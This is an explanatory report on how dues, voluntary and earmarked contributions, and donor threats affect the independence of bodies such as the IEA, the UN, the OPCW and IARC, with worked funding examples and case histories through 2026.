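# How funding models shape the independence of international scientific and safety bodies

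## What independence means for a body that others pay for

International scientific and safety bodies gather evidence, set technical standards or inspect conduct on behalf of many countries. They include the World Health Organization (WHO); the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research; and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which sends inspectors. None of them can raise taxes, so they depend on money from governments, foundations and companies. Some of these funders are also parties whose conduct the bodies may have to criticise. How the money is provided affects how much a funder can obtain by threatening to withdraw it.

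The International Energy Agency (IEA) faced such a threat in 2026. Industrialised countries founded the Paris agency after the 1973 oil crisis, and its yearly *World Energy Outlook* sets out several scenarios for the world's energy supply. One assumes net-zero emissions in 2050 and works out what would have to happen to get there. The United States wanted the agency to drop that scenario. At a meeting in February, the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, gave the agency a year to drop net zero or risk an American exit, according to AFP's *US threatens to leave IEA if net zero focus remains* (2026). Reuters' *Europe Recommits to Net Zero Emissions Despite US Threat to Leave IEA* (2026) reported that European members restated their commitment to cleaner fuel at the same meeting. The agency's director, Fatih Birol, would not yet commit to keeping or dropping the scenario. Wright repeated the threat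 in September. In November the IEA published the new outlook with the net-zero scenario still in it, according to Evans's *IEA* (2026), written for the climate news site Carbon Brief.

That looks like a body standing up to a large funder, but the IEA's actions the year before are harder to interpret. Its 2025 outlook brought back a scenario that counts only policies already in force, which shows more fossil fuel use. Mathiesen and Munster (2026), in *US two years behind on payments to energy club it threatened to leave*, described the greater prominence of such scenarios as an attempt to accommodate American views. The IEA denied that US pressure had produced the change, according to Reporter.gr's *IEA*. Energy modellers also have ordinary reasons to want a baseline of existing law, so the change alone doesn't show who is right.

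### Independent of whom, and in what

No intergovernmental body is independent of its member states as a group, and few people think it should be. Under the IEA's *Structure*, a Governing Board of energy ministers or their senior representatives approves the agency's budget and programme of work every two years and appoints the executive director every four. A weighted majority can decide questions about the programme, although the Board prefers consensus. If the Board had voted to drop the net-zero scenario, the decision might have been foolish, but it would have been the members' to make. Wright was instead asking for one member's threat to outweigh what other members openly wanted.

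A body can lack independence from a single dominant donor even when its governing organ works exactly as the founders intended. The UN Office of Counter-Terrorism is an extreme case. In *Funding Global Governance*, an article on the law of voluntary funding, Daugirdas notes that Qatar and Saudi Arabia supply more than 80 per cent of the office's budget, and that commentators blame this for its reluctance to examine abuses committed in the name of counter-terrorism. The commentators are inferring this, since nobody has observed the office with different donors.

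A body may also need independence from the industry whose products or conduct it assesses. The IEA takes advice from boards of oil and coal companies, among others, and with its Governing Board's approval it may accept voluntary money from "energy stakeholders" that are not countries. The WHO is stricter. Since 2016 its rules have barred it from taking private-sector money or in-kind help for normative work, which means setting standards and identifying best practice. Daugirdas points out that no parallel rule covers gifts from governments. A government that wants a lenient health or safety standard for a powerful domestic industry can therefore fund this work even though the companies cannot.

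It also matters which part of the work a funder can influence. In this report, scientific independence means the freedom to choose questions, reach findings and publish them without a funder's approval. Wright's demand concerned the choice of questions. He wanted the IEA to stop modelling a path to net zero altogether, not to alter a figure. Readers would find this sort of pressure hard to detect afterwards, since everything that remains in the report may be true. Donors can also shape the questions without threatening anyone, by paying for some projects and not others. Margaret Chan, then head of the WHO, complained in 2012 that its donations let "resources drive priorities".

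Most people fear interference with findings, which is probably the hardest kind to document, because an expert who leans towards a donor's preferred reading of ambiguous evidence leaves little trace. Daugirdas adds that suspicion alone can do damage, because a standard will persuade fewer people if they believe a donor paid to shape it, whether or not that is true.

The clearest evidence of funders' influence concerns publication. In 2016 the UN listed the Saudi-led coalition in Yemen among the parties to armed conflict that commit grave violations against children. Saudi Arabia threatened to cut its funding for counter-terrorism and humanitarian relief unless the secretary-general, Ban Ki-moon, took the coalition off the list, and he did. Unusually, he then told the press that he had weighed the listing against the prospect that children in Palestine, South Sudan, Syria and elsewhere would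 lose UN help. The threat came after the UN's staff had reached their finding, and it affected what the organisation was willing to leave in print.

Appointments affect every other part of a body's independence, since the people it hires will choose its questions and write its reports. Some donor states have made gifts to the WHO conditional on the hiring of their own nationals for the project, though the WHO's legal office tries to remove such conditions. Reappointment matters too. Zeid Ra'ad al-Hussein, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, declined to seek a second term because he thought that campaigning for one might mean muting his criticism of states. Ban was in his last months in office when he spoke about the Saudi threat, and Gro Harlem Brundtland was in her last months as WHO director-general when she publicly criticized China for its secrecy during the 2003 SARS outbreak.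 All three spoke most freely when they had the least need of states' support, though three cases are too few to establish a general pattern.

### What the statute grants and what the body does

A body's founding treaty may firmly guarantee its independence, but this formal independence may not hold once someone powerful objects. Its actual independence lies in how it acts under pressure, so if an agency has never displeased a funder, there is not yet evidence of whether it is independent in practice.

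In *Beyond Institutional Design*, the political scientist Ranjit Lall compared 53 international organisations and argued that they perform well when they have actual autonomy from states, and that autonomy written into their rules does not have this effect. In *Making International Institutions Work* (2023), he extended the argument to 54 institutions and argued that formal rules give limited protection, especially against powerful states. In his account, officials gain actual autonomy through their daily work. They build working alliances with groups other than national governments, such as non-governmental organisations, which defend the institution when a government puts pressure on it. Officials also do work that is hard for governments to monitor, which leaves them room to use their own judgement.

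Lall's findings may not fully apply to scientific bodies, for two reasons. His performance scores come from evaluations by donor governments, so a body may have scored well partly because it pleased its donors. He also measures performance, which includes tasks such as delivering food aid efficiently, and an organisation can do those very well without ever publishing anything a member state dislikes. His work supports the distinction between formal and actual independence better than it supports any particular way of securing candid science.

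### The ways of paying

Graham (2015) argued in *Money and multilateralism* that funding rules are a form of governance, because members decide together how to use compulsory payments, while individual donors decide how their restricted gifts are used. The terms below follow that idea.

An assessed contribution is a compulsory membership payment under a scale that the member states have agreed. If a payment is overdue, it is in arrears. Withholding is narrower, because the member must be deliberately not paying in order to change what the body does. In February 2026, two officials told Mathiesen and Munster that the United States was two years behind on its membership payments to the IEA. Those payments were in arrears, but lateness alone does not prove that Washington was withholding them to change the agency's work.

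A voluntary contribution is money that a state, foundation or company chooses to give and may stop giving. It is earmarked funding if the body may spend it only on the purpose, place or project the donor names. Core funding is money that the body's own governing organ or management may allocate, so it includes assessed contributions and gifts without an earmark. In a pooled fund, several donors combine their money and jointly allocate it for a broad purpose. In *Follow the Money*, Graham (2017) called this "minilateral" governance, meaning control by a group of contributors larger than one donor but smaller than the whole membership.

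In-kind support is staff, computing power, premises or access to systems provided instead of money. A multi-year commitment is a promise, binding or not, to provide funding at a stated level for several years. It can apply to dues as well as gifts. An endowment is invested capital whose returns pay for the body's work. A fee is the price a client agrees by contract to pay the body for a particular service. A levy is a compulsory charge on an industry under a general rule, with no contract between the body and each firm.

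| Type of funding | Who decides the amount | Who decides the use | How long it is promised | How easily it is stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed contribution | The members together, through the agreed scale | The governing organ | One budget period at a time, for as long as membership lasts | Not lawfully while the state remains a member, though states do fall behind; leaving ends it |
| Voluntary contribution without an earmark | The donor | The body | As long as the donor likes, often briefly | Easily, by not renewing |
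| Earmarked funding | The donor | The donor, within the agreement | The life of the project | Easily, by not renewing |
| Pooled fund | Each donor for its own share | The contributors jointly | The life of the fund or of each pledge | One donor can leave, but the others keep the fund going |
| In-kind support | The provider | Largely the provider, by its choice of what to lend | The term of the loan or agreement | Often at short notice, and the body may find no substitute |
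| Multi-year commitment | The donor, or the members together | Depends on whether the money is core or earmarked | Several years | With difficulty if binding, easily if not |
| Endowment | The original giver, then the markets and the spending rule | The body or its trustees, within the terms of the gift | Indefinitely | The giver normally cannot take it back; bad returns can shrink it |
| Fee | The client and the body, by contract | The body, once it has done the work | One contract | Easily, if the client can go elsewhere |
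| Levy | The legislature or regulator that makes the rule | The body, or the authority that collects the money | Until the rule changes | No single firm can stop it; the rule-maker can |

Every funding arrangement in the table leaves somebody with influence. Under a levy, a legislature decides on the funding instead of each firm, but the firms may lobby it together. The table describes the rules, which payers don't always follow, as the American arrears at the IEA show.

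### Two theories of what funders' control does

Principal-agent theory treats the member states as a principal and the international body as the agent they hire. The agent knows more about its work than the principal does, and watching it closely is expensive, so it gains room to pursue its own ends. Lall traces one version to the economists Roland Vaubel and Axel Dreher, who expected officials to enlarge their budgets and influence at the states' expense. On this view, control over money is a safeguard that lets funders return a straying body to its mandate. Wright's case against the IEA takes this form. He wanted the agency to return to its "core mission" and drop what he regarded as politically popular scenarios.

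Much then depends on who the principal is. *Does earmarked funding affect the performance of international organisations?* (Reinsberg and Siauwijaya, 2024) applies the theory to types of funding. Core money comes from the members as one collective principal, which dilutes each donor's influence, whereas earmarked money creates many principals, each with its own contract. A heavily earmarked body may be tightly controlled and still depart from the mandate its members agreed, because its donors want different things. Lall instead sees the principal as the party most likely to misbehave, because states want common goals when they found an organisation and national advantages once it exists.

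Resource dependence theory, which comes from the study of organisations, predicts that a body will defer to a supplier if it gets most of a necessary resource from that supplier and could not get it elsewhere, whatever its statute provides. The resource need not be money. A body that tests AI models, for example, may depend on a developer's permission to examine them. Daugirdas describes the same mechanism among international organisations. They negotiate "from a position of weakness" because they compete with other recipients for gifts, and an official who refuses a donor's condition may lose the whole project.

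Suppose a member raises its share of a body's income from 5 to 40 per cent and demands closer reporting in return. The version of principal-agent theory concerned with officials escaping control predicts that the body's work will move closer to its mandate, because the member now has both the motive and the means to monitor it. Resource dependence theory predicts that the work will move towards whatever the member wants. If the member wants what the mandate requires, both theories predict the same result, so observing that result can't show which is right.

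At the IEA the two theories diverge, and neither fits neatly. The charge of drift is weak because member governments had asked for advice on meeting their climate goals, as *US Threatens to Leave IEA Unless Agency Reforms on Climate Issues* (2026), Offshore Engineer's reprint of a Reuters report, explains. The survival of the net-zero scenario counts against a simple dependence theory. A defender of that theory could answer that the IEA also needs its European members and deferred to them. This may be right, but the theory can easily fit either outcome unless somebody states beforehand which supplier the body cannot replace.

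### Measuring exposure

Dependence on money, at least, allows a rough calculation. The question is how long a body could carry on at its present level of spending if one donor stopped paying tomorrow:

months of cover = reserves / (monthly spending − remaining monthly income)

Two hypothetical bodies each receive and spend 120 million dollars a year, or 10 million a month, and hold 20 million in reserves. The first gets 40 per cent of its income from one donor. If that donor leaves, the body falls short by 4 million a month, and its reserves last 5 months. The second body's largest donor gives 5 per cent. If that donor leaves, the shortfall is 0.5 million a month, and the reserves last 40 months. The first body would need 160 million dollars in reserves to last as long, which is more than its annual budget.

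Five months is a short time to replace a government donor. On a two-year budget cycle like the IEA's, the money could run out long before the members were next due to set a budget. The second body's 40 months would outlast a whole cycle, leaving time to find other donors or to shrink in an orderly way. This advantage depends on donors acting separately, because if eight donors giving 5 per cent each left together, the second body would also have 5 months. The calculation should include only reserves that the body may spend freely, which excludes unspent earmarked money.

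For the IEA, the answer depends on the American share of its funding, which press reports put at different levels. Offshore Engineer puts it at around a quarter of the agency's funding, while Industrial Info Resources' *US Threatens to Leave International Energy Agency Over Climate-Focused Forecasts*, citing the New York Times, gives about 14 per cent of the budget, possibly because one figure counts only dues and the other counts all income. On the 2024 budget of 77.9 million euros, the lower share comes to about 0.9 million a month and the higher to about 1.6 million. Every 10 million euros of free reserves would therefore replace the American money for about eleven months at the lower share or six at the higher. If the United States was two years behind on its payments, the agency had already been managing without much of this money, and the threat to leave must have carried weight largely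 for another reason, such as the loss of its most powerful member.

A low number of months means that a donor could hurt the body, but the body may still not give way. The WHO and the UN human rights office both rely heavily on voluntary money, which made up more than 80 per cent of the WHO's funding in the years Daugirdas describes and 63 per cent of the human rights office's 179 million dollar budget in 2019. The WHO largely avoids criticising member states in public, and it reports their compliance with the rules on disease outbreaks without identifying the countries. The High Commissioner for Human Rights, however, criticises governments fairly often, because that is an essential part of the job and a commissioner who kept quiet would visibly be failing at it.

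The formula also would not have predicted Ban's decision in 2016. He was worried about the threat to relief programmes elsewhere in the UN, not about paying the staff who compiled the list. The formula could have shown that their office had enough money to run for years.

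## Compulsory dues, and what happens when a large member withholds them

Much of the money that Saudi Arabia threatened to cut in 2016 was voluntary, so cutting it would not have broken any rule. Assessed contributions are meant to prevent this kind of bargaining, because a member owes them whether or not it likes what the body publishes. But large members have often paid late, paid only part of what they owed, or attached conditions, and the bodies have few ways to make them pay.

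### How the UN sets and collects its dues

The General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, approves the UN's regular budget. Article 17 of the UN Charter obliges the members to pay for it in shares that the Assembly sets. The shares are based on capacity to pay. A Committee on Contributions starts from each country's national income, averaged over several years, and makes deductions for heavy debt and low income per head. GZERO Media's *The UN's "major donor syndrome"* explains that the deduction for low income per head has reduced China's share in the past.

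Each UN member pays between 0.001 and 22 per cent of the regular budget. For the 2026 budget of $3.45 billion, that is between about $34,500 and about $759 million. Only the United States pays the maximum rate. China pays 20 per cent and Japan 6.9 per cent, according to Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026), which summarises a report by the US Congressional Research Service. The United States and China therefore supply 42 per cent of the money. Peacekeeping has a separate budget, for which the five permanent members of the Security Council pay higher rates, and the American share is 26.15 per cent.

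UN members should pay their dues within 30 days of receiving the invoice, but only 55 did so for the 2026 regular budget, according to Business Standard's *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch* (2026). Late payment alone carries no penalty. But under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a member loses its vote in the General Assembly once its arrears equal what it owed for the previous two full years, unless the Assembly accepts that it could not pay for reasons beyond its control. Venezuela has lost its vote over a debt of about $38 million.

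The ceiling lowers the largest payer's bill and also limits the UN's dependence on that payer. In 1985 the Swedish prime minister, Olof Palme, suggested that no member should pay more than 10 per cent. With that limit, a given reserve could cover the largest payer's missing dues for more than twice as long.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that sets safety and pollution rules for ships, instead bases most of each member's dues on the tonnage of merchant ships sailing under that member's flag. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands register ships for foreign owners, so they have been among the largest payers, ahead of countries with far bigger economies. If they stopped paying, the IMO would immediately have a significant budget gap, while the loss of their dues to the UN's regular budget would have little effect. These countries also earn fees from the industry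 that the IMO regulates, which gives shipowners an indirect route to the agency's main funders.

It is hard to tell how much of these states' influence at the IMO comes from their dues. Many IMO treaties enter into force only after states with a set share of the world's tonnage have ratified them, so states with large registries would have influence even if they paid no dues. States that pay little can also apply pressure. In October 2025 the IMO's members were due to adopt a charge on ships' greenhouse gas emissions. The United States, whose flag covers only a small part of the world's merchant fleet, threatened the measure's supporters with tariffs, visa restrictions and port fees. The members then voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year.

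### The argument for dues, and the duty to pay

The argument that compulsory dues protect independence rests on the legal duty to pay. Because membership obliges a state to pay, it can't attach conditions to its money, and the members decide together how the body will spend it. A government that dislikes a finding therefore has only one vote and can't use its dues to influence the result. This argument assumes that states do pay, or that withholding dues harms them more than it harms the body.

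In the 1960s, the Soviet Union and France refused to pay for UN peacekeeping operations that they considered unlawful. The International Court of Justice advised in 1962 that the costs were expenses of the organisation, which meant that members owed them under Article 17 of the UN Charter. By 1964 the Soviet Union owed enough to lose its General Assembly vote under Article 19, and the United States wanted the Assembly to apply the rule. The Assembly avoided the decision by going almost a whole session without formal votes. The United States dropped its demand in August 1965, but its ambassador, Arthur Goldberg, said that if other members could make exceptions to the duty to pay, his country reserved the same right.

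Article 19 also lets a large member owe a great deal without losing its vote. The American share of the 2026 budgets is about $759 million for regular work and $1.33 billion for peacekeeping, or roughly $2.1 billion a year. By this rough calculation, the United States can stay about $4 billion behind indefinitely and keep its vote. It appears to have done this. In September 2026 it paid $827 million, and a UN spokesman then confirmed that it no longer risked losing its vote in 2027, according to UNN's *The US paid off part of its debt to the UN*. At the end of that month it still owed $4.26 billion.

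When a journalist asked Secretary-General António Guterres early in 2026 why he was confident that the United States would pay, he answered, "Obligations are obligations" (*Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*). He was right that the dues are legally binding, but he gave no reason to expect that the United States would pay them.

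In October 2011 the members of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, admitted Palestine by 107 votes to 14, with 52 abstentions. American laws of 1990 and 1994 barred payments to any UN agency that did this and gave the president no power to make an exception, so the Obama administration stopped paying at once. UNESCO lost 22 per cent of its income from compulsory dues, froze hiring, cut programmes and opened an emergency fund. Voluntary donations from Qatar, Saudi Arabia and others replaced part of the missing dues.

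The United States lost its vote in UNESCO's General Conference in 2013 but continued to withhold its dues, and it left at the end of 2018 with more than $600 million unpaid. It rejoined in 2023, after Congress had allowed payments to resume, and announced in July 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026.

Palestine remained a member of UNESCO after the United States withheld its dues. American law made the cutoff automatic, so diplomats had little to offer in a negotiation once UNESCO had voted to admit Palestine. The law may have worked better as a deterrent. Ban Ki-moon warned that other UN agencies could also lose their American funding if the Palestinians applied to join them. The Palestinians did not become full members of the WHO in the following years, although they may have had other reasons for waiting. UNESCO kept its independence in that it did not reverse its decision,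 but it had far less money for the rest of its work.

### Who decides the budget

UN members approve the budget together, but the United States, the largest payer, has used its dues to change how they do so. In 1985 Congress voted to cut the American contribution from 25 to 20 per cent of the budget unless the UN gave members budget votes in proportion to what they paid. The General Assembly refused, but the next year it agreed to seek early consensus on the size of the budget, which gave each large payer something close to a veto. In 1999 Congress offered to pay $926 million of old debt if the UN met conditions that included a lower American share. The Assembly reduced the ceiling on any member's share from 25 to 22 per cent in 2000, so the present scale is partly a result of withholding.

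Governments that pay their dues on time can also put pressure on a body by limiting its budget. Under zero real growth, members let the budget rise only with inflation, while under zero nominal growth they keep it constant. If prices rise by 3 per cent a year, a frozen budget buys about 14 per cent less after five years and about a quarter less after ten. Large payers have pressed for such limits across the UN system since the 1980s, often in the name of efficiency.

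Governments can hold a body's budget at zero growth without breaking any law or saying which work they dislike. The body then has to choose what to cut, and it may find an inspection or a slow scientific assessment easier to postpone than a salary. If donors offer voluntary money to fill the gap, they can choose which work survives, as has happened at the WHO. An outside observer would have trouble telling whether a government wanted less waste or less scrutiny, because it would vote for the same total in either case.

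Pressure on particular posts is easier to see. In December 2025 Russia proposed an amendment on resources for certain Human Rights Council resolutions, and Cuba proposed one concerning the adviser on mass atrocities. The Assembly rejected Russia's by 84 votes to 14 and Cuba's by 80 to 20, with more than 50 abstentions each time, according to a United Nations meeting record. The following summer China, with Russian support, tried to remove human rights posts from the peacekeeping budget. European and other delegations saved most of them, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Takes Key Step to Ease Financial Crisis Fueled by US, China* (2026).

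In these votes, joint decision-making limited a large payer's influence, as its defenders claim it does. The payer asked for cuts to work that might embarrass it, but a coalition of other members stopped most of them. The coalition could only keep the posts in the budget, however, and the UN still needed cash to fill them.

### Two attempts to buy a result

The United States was the largest contributor to the OPCW, paying about 22 per cent of its budget, and US officials let other members know that the money was at risk while José Bustani remained head of the agency. Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, had run it since 1997, and its members had reappointed him unanimously in 2000 for a term ending in 2005. He was encouraging Iraq to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have opened the country to OPCW inspectors while the US government was building a case for war. Bustani believed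 Washington wanted him gone for this reason. American officials instead accused him of mismanagement and of taking the agency beyond its proper role.

In March 2002 an American motion of no confidence in Bustani failed in the Executive Council, the smaller of the agency's two governing bodies. The United States then called a special session of all members, who dismissed him on 22 April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. The motion needed a two-thirds majority, not counting abstentions, so the votes of about a third of the agency's roughly 145 members were enough to remove him.

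Some of the 48 governments may have believed the charges, and others may have wanted to please Washington for reasons unrelated to the OPCW, so the vote does not show how many were thinking about money. Still, a government that valued the agency and had no strong view of its director had good reason to remove him, since keeping him might have cost the agency a fifth of its budget. The threat to the common budget therefore gave other members a reason to vote with the largest payer, whereas the usual argument for dues assumes that joint decisions dilute that payer's influence.

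Bustani took his case to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. In July 2003 the tribunal ruled that his dismissal was unlawful. It reasoned that if governments could remove the head of an agency at their discretion, international officials would be exposed to political pressure and could not do their jobs independently. It awarded him his lost pay and 50,000 euros in moral damages. The judgment came fifteen months after the vote and did not return him to office, so it did not protect the agency from the threat.

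The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the WHO's cancer agency in Lyon, faced similar pressure and kept its finding. In March 2015, a group of outside experts it had convened classified glyphosate, the active ingredient in the weedkiller Roundup, as "probably carcinogenic to humans". Several regulators disagreed, partly because IARC assesses whether a substance can cause cancer at all, while regulators usually assess whether it is likely to do so at the doses people receive.

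Republican committee chairmen in the US House of Representatives then questioned IARC's American funding. In 2016 Jason Chaffetz asked the National Institutes of Health to account for its grants to the agency. Late in 2017 Lamar Smith demanded answers about changes between drafts of the glyphosate review and warned that future funding was in doubt. IARC's director, Christopher Wild, replied that the changes came from the experts' deliberations, and declined to send a witness to a hearing in February 2018. IARC kept its classification of glyphosate. In 2019 it published revised rules for its evaluations, which gave more detail on how experts should weigh evidence. It had last revised the rules in 2006, so an update would have been reasonable without pressure.

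IARC is an imperfect test of how dues affect independence, because much of the American money in question consisted of research grants, which are voluntary. IARC was also safer than the OPCW under Bustani. About two dozen states paid its dues, and the chairmen could not cut off the American share by themselves. Outside experts had already published the finding, so the director could not have withdrawn it quietly. At the OPCW, the members could remove Bustani, as the United States wanted, with a single vote.

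### The UN's cash crisis in 2026

The UN began 2026 with $1.56 billion in unpaid dues, more than twice as much as a year earlier (Massoud, *UN warns of risk of 'imminent financial collapse'*, 2026). It had collected 76.7 per cent of what members owed for 2025. The UN cannot borrow from banks, so it had been using up its own reserves. According to *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (2026), a commentary by the financial controller Jose Navarro, in autumn 2025 the UN took $250 million from its Working Capital Fund to pay September's salaries, then $226.9 million from a special account and $130 million from closed tribunals.

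In late January Guterres wrote to all members that the UN faced "imminent financial collapse" by July. He said the UN had survived late payments before, but governments had now announced that they would not pay at all. A UN official put the American debt at more than $4.6 billion, of which $2.196 billion was for the regular budget and most of the rest for peacekeeping. Some of the peacekeeping debt arose because Congress in 1994 capped American payments at 25 per cent of the peacekeeping budget, below the rate the UN charges. On the 2026 budget that gap is only about $59 million a year, so it explains a slow build-up of debt much better than a sudden crisis.

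One of the UN's own rules made the shortage worse. If the UN spent less than its budget, it had to credit the difference against members' next bills, even when it had spent less only because some of them had not paid. Suppose a body has a budget of $100 million and a member that owes 22 per cent of it pays nothing. The body collects and spends $78 million, then must credit the "unspent" $22 million to all members, including the one that did not pay. The other members receive about $17 million of that credit, so next year they pay about $61 million instead of $78 million.

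Under its previous rule for unspent funds, the UN would have had to return about $1.3 billion in 2027, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Endorses New Methodology for Unspent Funds*. On 30 June 2026 the General Assembly agreed to try a different method for four years. Under the Assembly's *Credit-return methodology* (2026), the UN automatically returns unspent money only if it received the cash, and it uses the credits of members in arrears to reduce their debts. One member's failure to pay therefore no longer shrinks other members' bills. This reduces the damage a withholder can do but doesn't make anyone pay. The UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, compared the change to getting a leaking boat to the coast for repair, according to Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026).

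On the day after the decision, Ramanathan expected cash for the regular budget to last only until the end of August. The National's *UN member states approve budget reform to ease 'Kafkaesque' cash crisis* (2026) reported that the UN had collected about 56 per cent of the year's dues. Two payments then kept the budget from running out of cash. China paid $641.4 million on 1 September, and the United States paid within weeks, with $725 million of its payment going to the regular budget.

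By the end of September, 141 members had paid their regular dues in full, five more than a year earlier. The United States owed about 90 per cent of the $1.46 billion in unpaid regular dues. Unpaid peacekeeping dues had risen over the year from $3.7 billion to $4.1 billion. In October Guterres proposed a 2027 budget of $3.3 billion, 1.2 per cent below the 2026 level, with further cuts to posts, according to allAfrica (2026).

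The United States openly set conditions for paying its dues. Its ambassador, Mike Waltz, declared an end to "blank checks" in January, and in April the government told the UN that it would not release the money unless the organisation cut its costs and acted against Chinese influence. The UN had by then abolished some 2,900 posts and reduced its regular budget by about 7 per cent. The American mission says the 2026 budget saved the United States $570 million in dues. Some of these cuts might have happened without American demands, since an organisation that has not received its money must spend less. Even so, the United States got a smaller UN, and it paid less than a fifth of its debt in September.

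The funding shortage hurt the UN's human rights work without anyone having to ask for cuts to it. Human Rights Watch argues that the shortage fell disproportionately on the UN's human rights operations, which were already short of staff and money. GZERO Media describes the UN as struggling to fund human rights projects in 87 countries.

The OPCW had a similar problem by November 2026. It was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget and had exhausted an €8 million reserve, according to The Straits Times' *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*. By October the United States had paid only a fifth of the €17 million it owed for the year. The agency's new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff that operational work would pause in December, including deployments to Syria, where inspectors had found large undeclared stocks of chemical weapons.

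In 2002, the United States demanded that the OPCW's director leave. Reports of the 2026 shortfall mention no similar demand. *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (Stricker, 2026) notes that the State Department itself has described the affected agencies as serving American security. The debt may therefore be arrears without being withholding in the strict sense. But the arms-control scholar Gregory Koblentz expects the shortage to prevent new investigations, including one into Russia's use of chemical weapons in Ukraine. If he is right, a member that doesn't object to a finding could still prevent the agency from reaching it by failing to pay its dues.

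### Withholding as a check on spending

Many American legislators see withholding as a normal use of their power over public money. A parliament that must pay whatever a foreign majority votes for gives up part of that power, and its voters cannot remove the foreign governments responsible. The United States pays 22,000 times as much towards the regular budget as a member at the floor rate, and each has one vote. Brett Schaefer, who sat on the Committee on Contributions from 2019 to 2021, told GZERO Media that it was not unreasonable for the two largest payers to want more control.

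Withholding has sometimes improved how the UN is run. In 1994 Congress held back part of the American dues until the UN had an independent inspector of its spending, and the General Assembly created the Office of Internal Oversight Services that year. The demand was public, the UN could meet it, and it concerned how officials handled money rather than any finding about a member state. Threats to withhold money over who should lead the OPCW, or over how a panel of experts had classified a weedkiller, are much harder to defend as financial control.

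International lawyers have closely examined whether a state ever has a legal right to withhold dues, as Daugirdas notes. A state that refuses its share of one activity because it considers it unlawful has a better case than one that holds back its general dues until it gets its way. As a practical version of this distinction, Navarro proposes that a government objecting to particular spending should state the problem, itemise what it is withholding and negotiate. Most of the American debt in 2026 would fail that test because it was not tied to named activities. The Assembly takes a stricter position, calling in its June resolution for payment "on time, in full and without conditions".

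The appeal to taxpayers' representatives also holds only if the legislature is the one withholding dues. That was the case at UNESCO, because Congress had passed the laws that blocked payment. It is less clear for the recent arrears. In August 2025 the White House moved to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign spending that Congress had already approved, including money for dues to international organisations. It did so too late in the financial year for Congress to respond in the ordinary way.

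## Voluntary and earmarked money, and who sets the priorities

More than half of the UN's money comes from voluntary, earmarked contributions rather than dues. *How Funding Sidelined Multilateralism at the United Nations* (Graham, 2024) puts the earmarked share of the UN's $60 billion in funding for 2021 at 61 per cent. The share was nearly 80 per cent in the UN development system, the agencies and funds that deliver aid and run projects.

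### How an earmark moves a decision

A hypothetical body has 190 members, each with one vote. They approve a programme worth $100 million, with $50 million for tracking diseases, $30 million for training and $20 million for inspections. Their dues bring in only $40 million, so the secretariat has to raise the other $60 million from donors.

When a donor government offers money for disease tracking in countries that it names, it negotiates the terms with the secretariat, including what reports it will receive. The other members normally have no vote on the agreement. At the WHO, for example, members have delegated the power to accept gifts to the director-general, who must check that any conditions fit the organisation's policies. If the secretariat asks for looser terms, the donor can take its money to another organisation.

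The members may still get what they voted for, because the secretariat can choose how to divide its core money among activities. Suppose donors give $40 million for disease tracking, $15 million for training and $5 million for inspections. The secretariat adds $10 million from dues to disease tracking and $15 million to each of the other two. The totals are then $50 million, $30 million and $20 million, which match the members' plan. The secretariat can correct for donors' choices in this way as long as donors don't earmark more for any activity than the members wanted to spend on it in total.

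If the donors instead put all $60 million into disease tracking, only $40 million is left for training and inspections, $10 million less than the members wanted. If dues bring in only $20 million and donors put $80 million into disease tracking, the other two activities share $20 million. The donors have then set the priorities, although every member still has its vote. The UN development system has roughly this 20/80 split between core and earmarked money.

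Real bodies have less room to correct than this, because core money also has to pay for management and premises. Reinsberg and Siauwijaya add that agencies often spend core money courting donors. The secretariat also learns which activities donors will pay for and may leave the others out when it drafts the next programme, so the members end up voting on a plan that donors have already influenced.

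Graham thinks this undermines both sides of an old argument about the UN. Supporters value equal voting because it gives poorer countries a say that they lack at the World Bank, where votes depend on financial contributions. But equal votes matter much less if the governing bodies don't allocate most of the money. Critics complain that equal voting gives rich countries too little influence, but these countries already influence how their contributions are spent when they earmark them.

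Earmarks also differ in how much they let the recipient decide. A gift for health in Africa leaves an organisation many more decisions than a gift for one clinic. The Earmarked Funding Dataset, from the University of Glasgow's *Resourcing International Organisations* project, covers 342,812 activities at more than 340 organisations between 1990 and 2020. It grades each earmark by how narrowly the donor has fixed the theme, the place and the institutional arrangements.

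### From a ban on earmarks to their dominance

The UN's early voluntary funds, the Expanded Programme of Technical Assistance and the Special Fund, let states decide whether to give and how much, but not what the money was for. Both funds helped poorer countries with expertise and development projects. In Graham's account, making the funds voluntary had already increased donors' influence, and the ban on earmarks was the main limit on that influence.

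The Soviet Union got around the ban by giving money in a currency that the UN could not convert and could spend only on Soviet goods and services. The Netherlands and Sweden later offered extra contributions for specific purposes because they wanted the UN to do more. In 1967 the UN Development Programme (UNDP), which had replaced the two funds, lifted its ban.

During the late 1970s and the 1980s, donors set up more and more trust funds for their own purposes. The United States, losing patience with equal voting, encouraged the trend, but the Netherlands, Italy, Canada and Sweden also took part. From the 1990s earmarked money rose steadily while other funding levelled off, and became dominant some 40 years after the rule change. Graham argues that governments could never have openly agreed to take control of the money away from the UN's governing bodies. The small technical rule change aroused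 little suspicion, and later governments used it to restrain the UN's work, which the sponsors of the change had not intended.

The change may have been less accidental than this suggests. The UN's first permanent financial regulations, adopted in 1950, already allowed donors to specify what their money was for. The two technical-assistance funds were therefore stricter than the UN's general rules, and the UNDP's decision brought it into line with those rules.

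The earmarked share has probably grown since 2021. Core contributions to the UN system fell by 27 per cent in 2025, the largest annual drop on record, according to the Dag Hammarskjöld Foundation's *Cut to the quick* (2026). The foundation also reports a projected fall of 12 per cent that year in all contributions to the UN's development and humanitarian work. If the two figures cover the same money, the core share shrank by about a sixth.

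### What the studies measured

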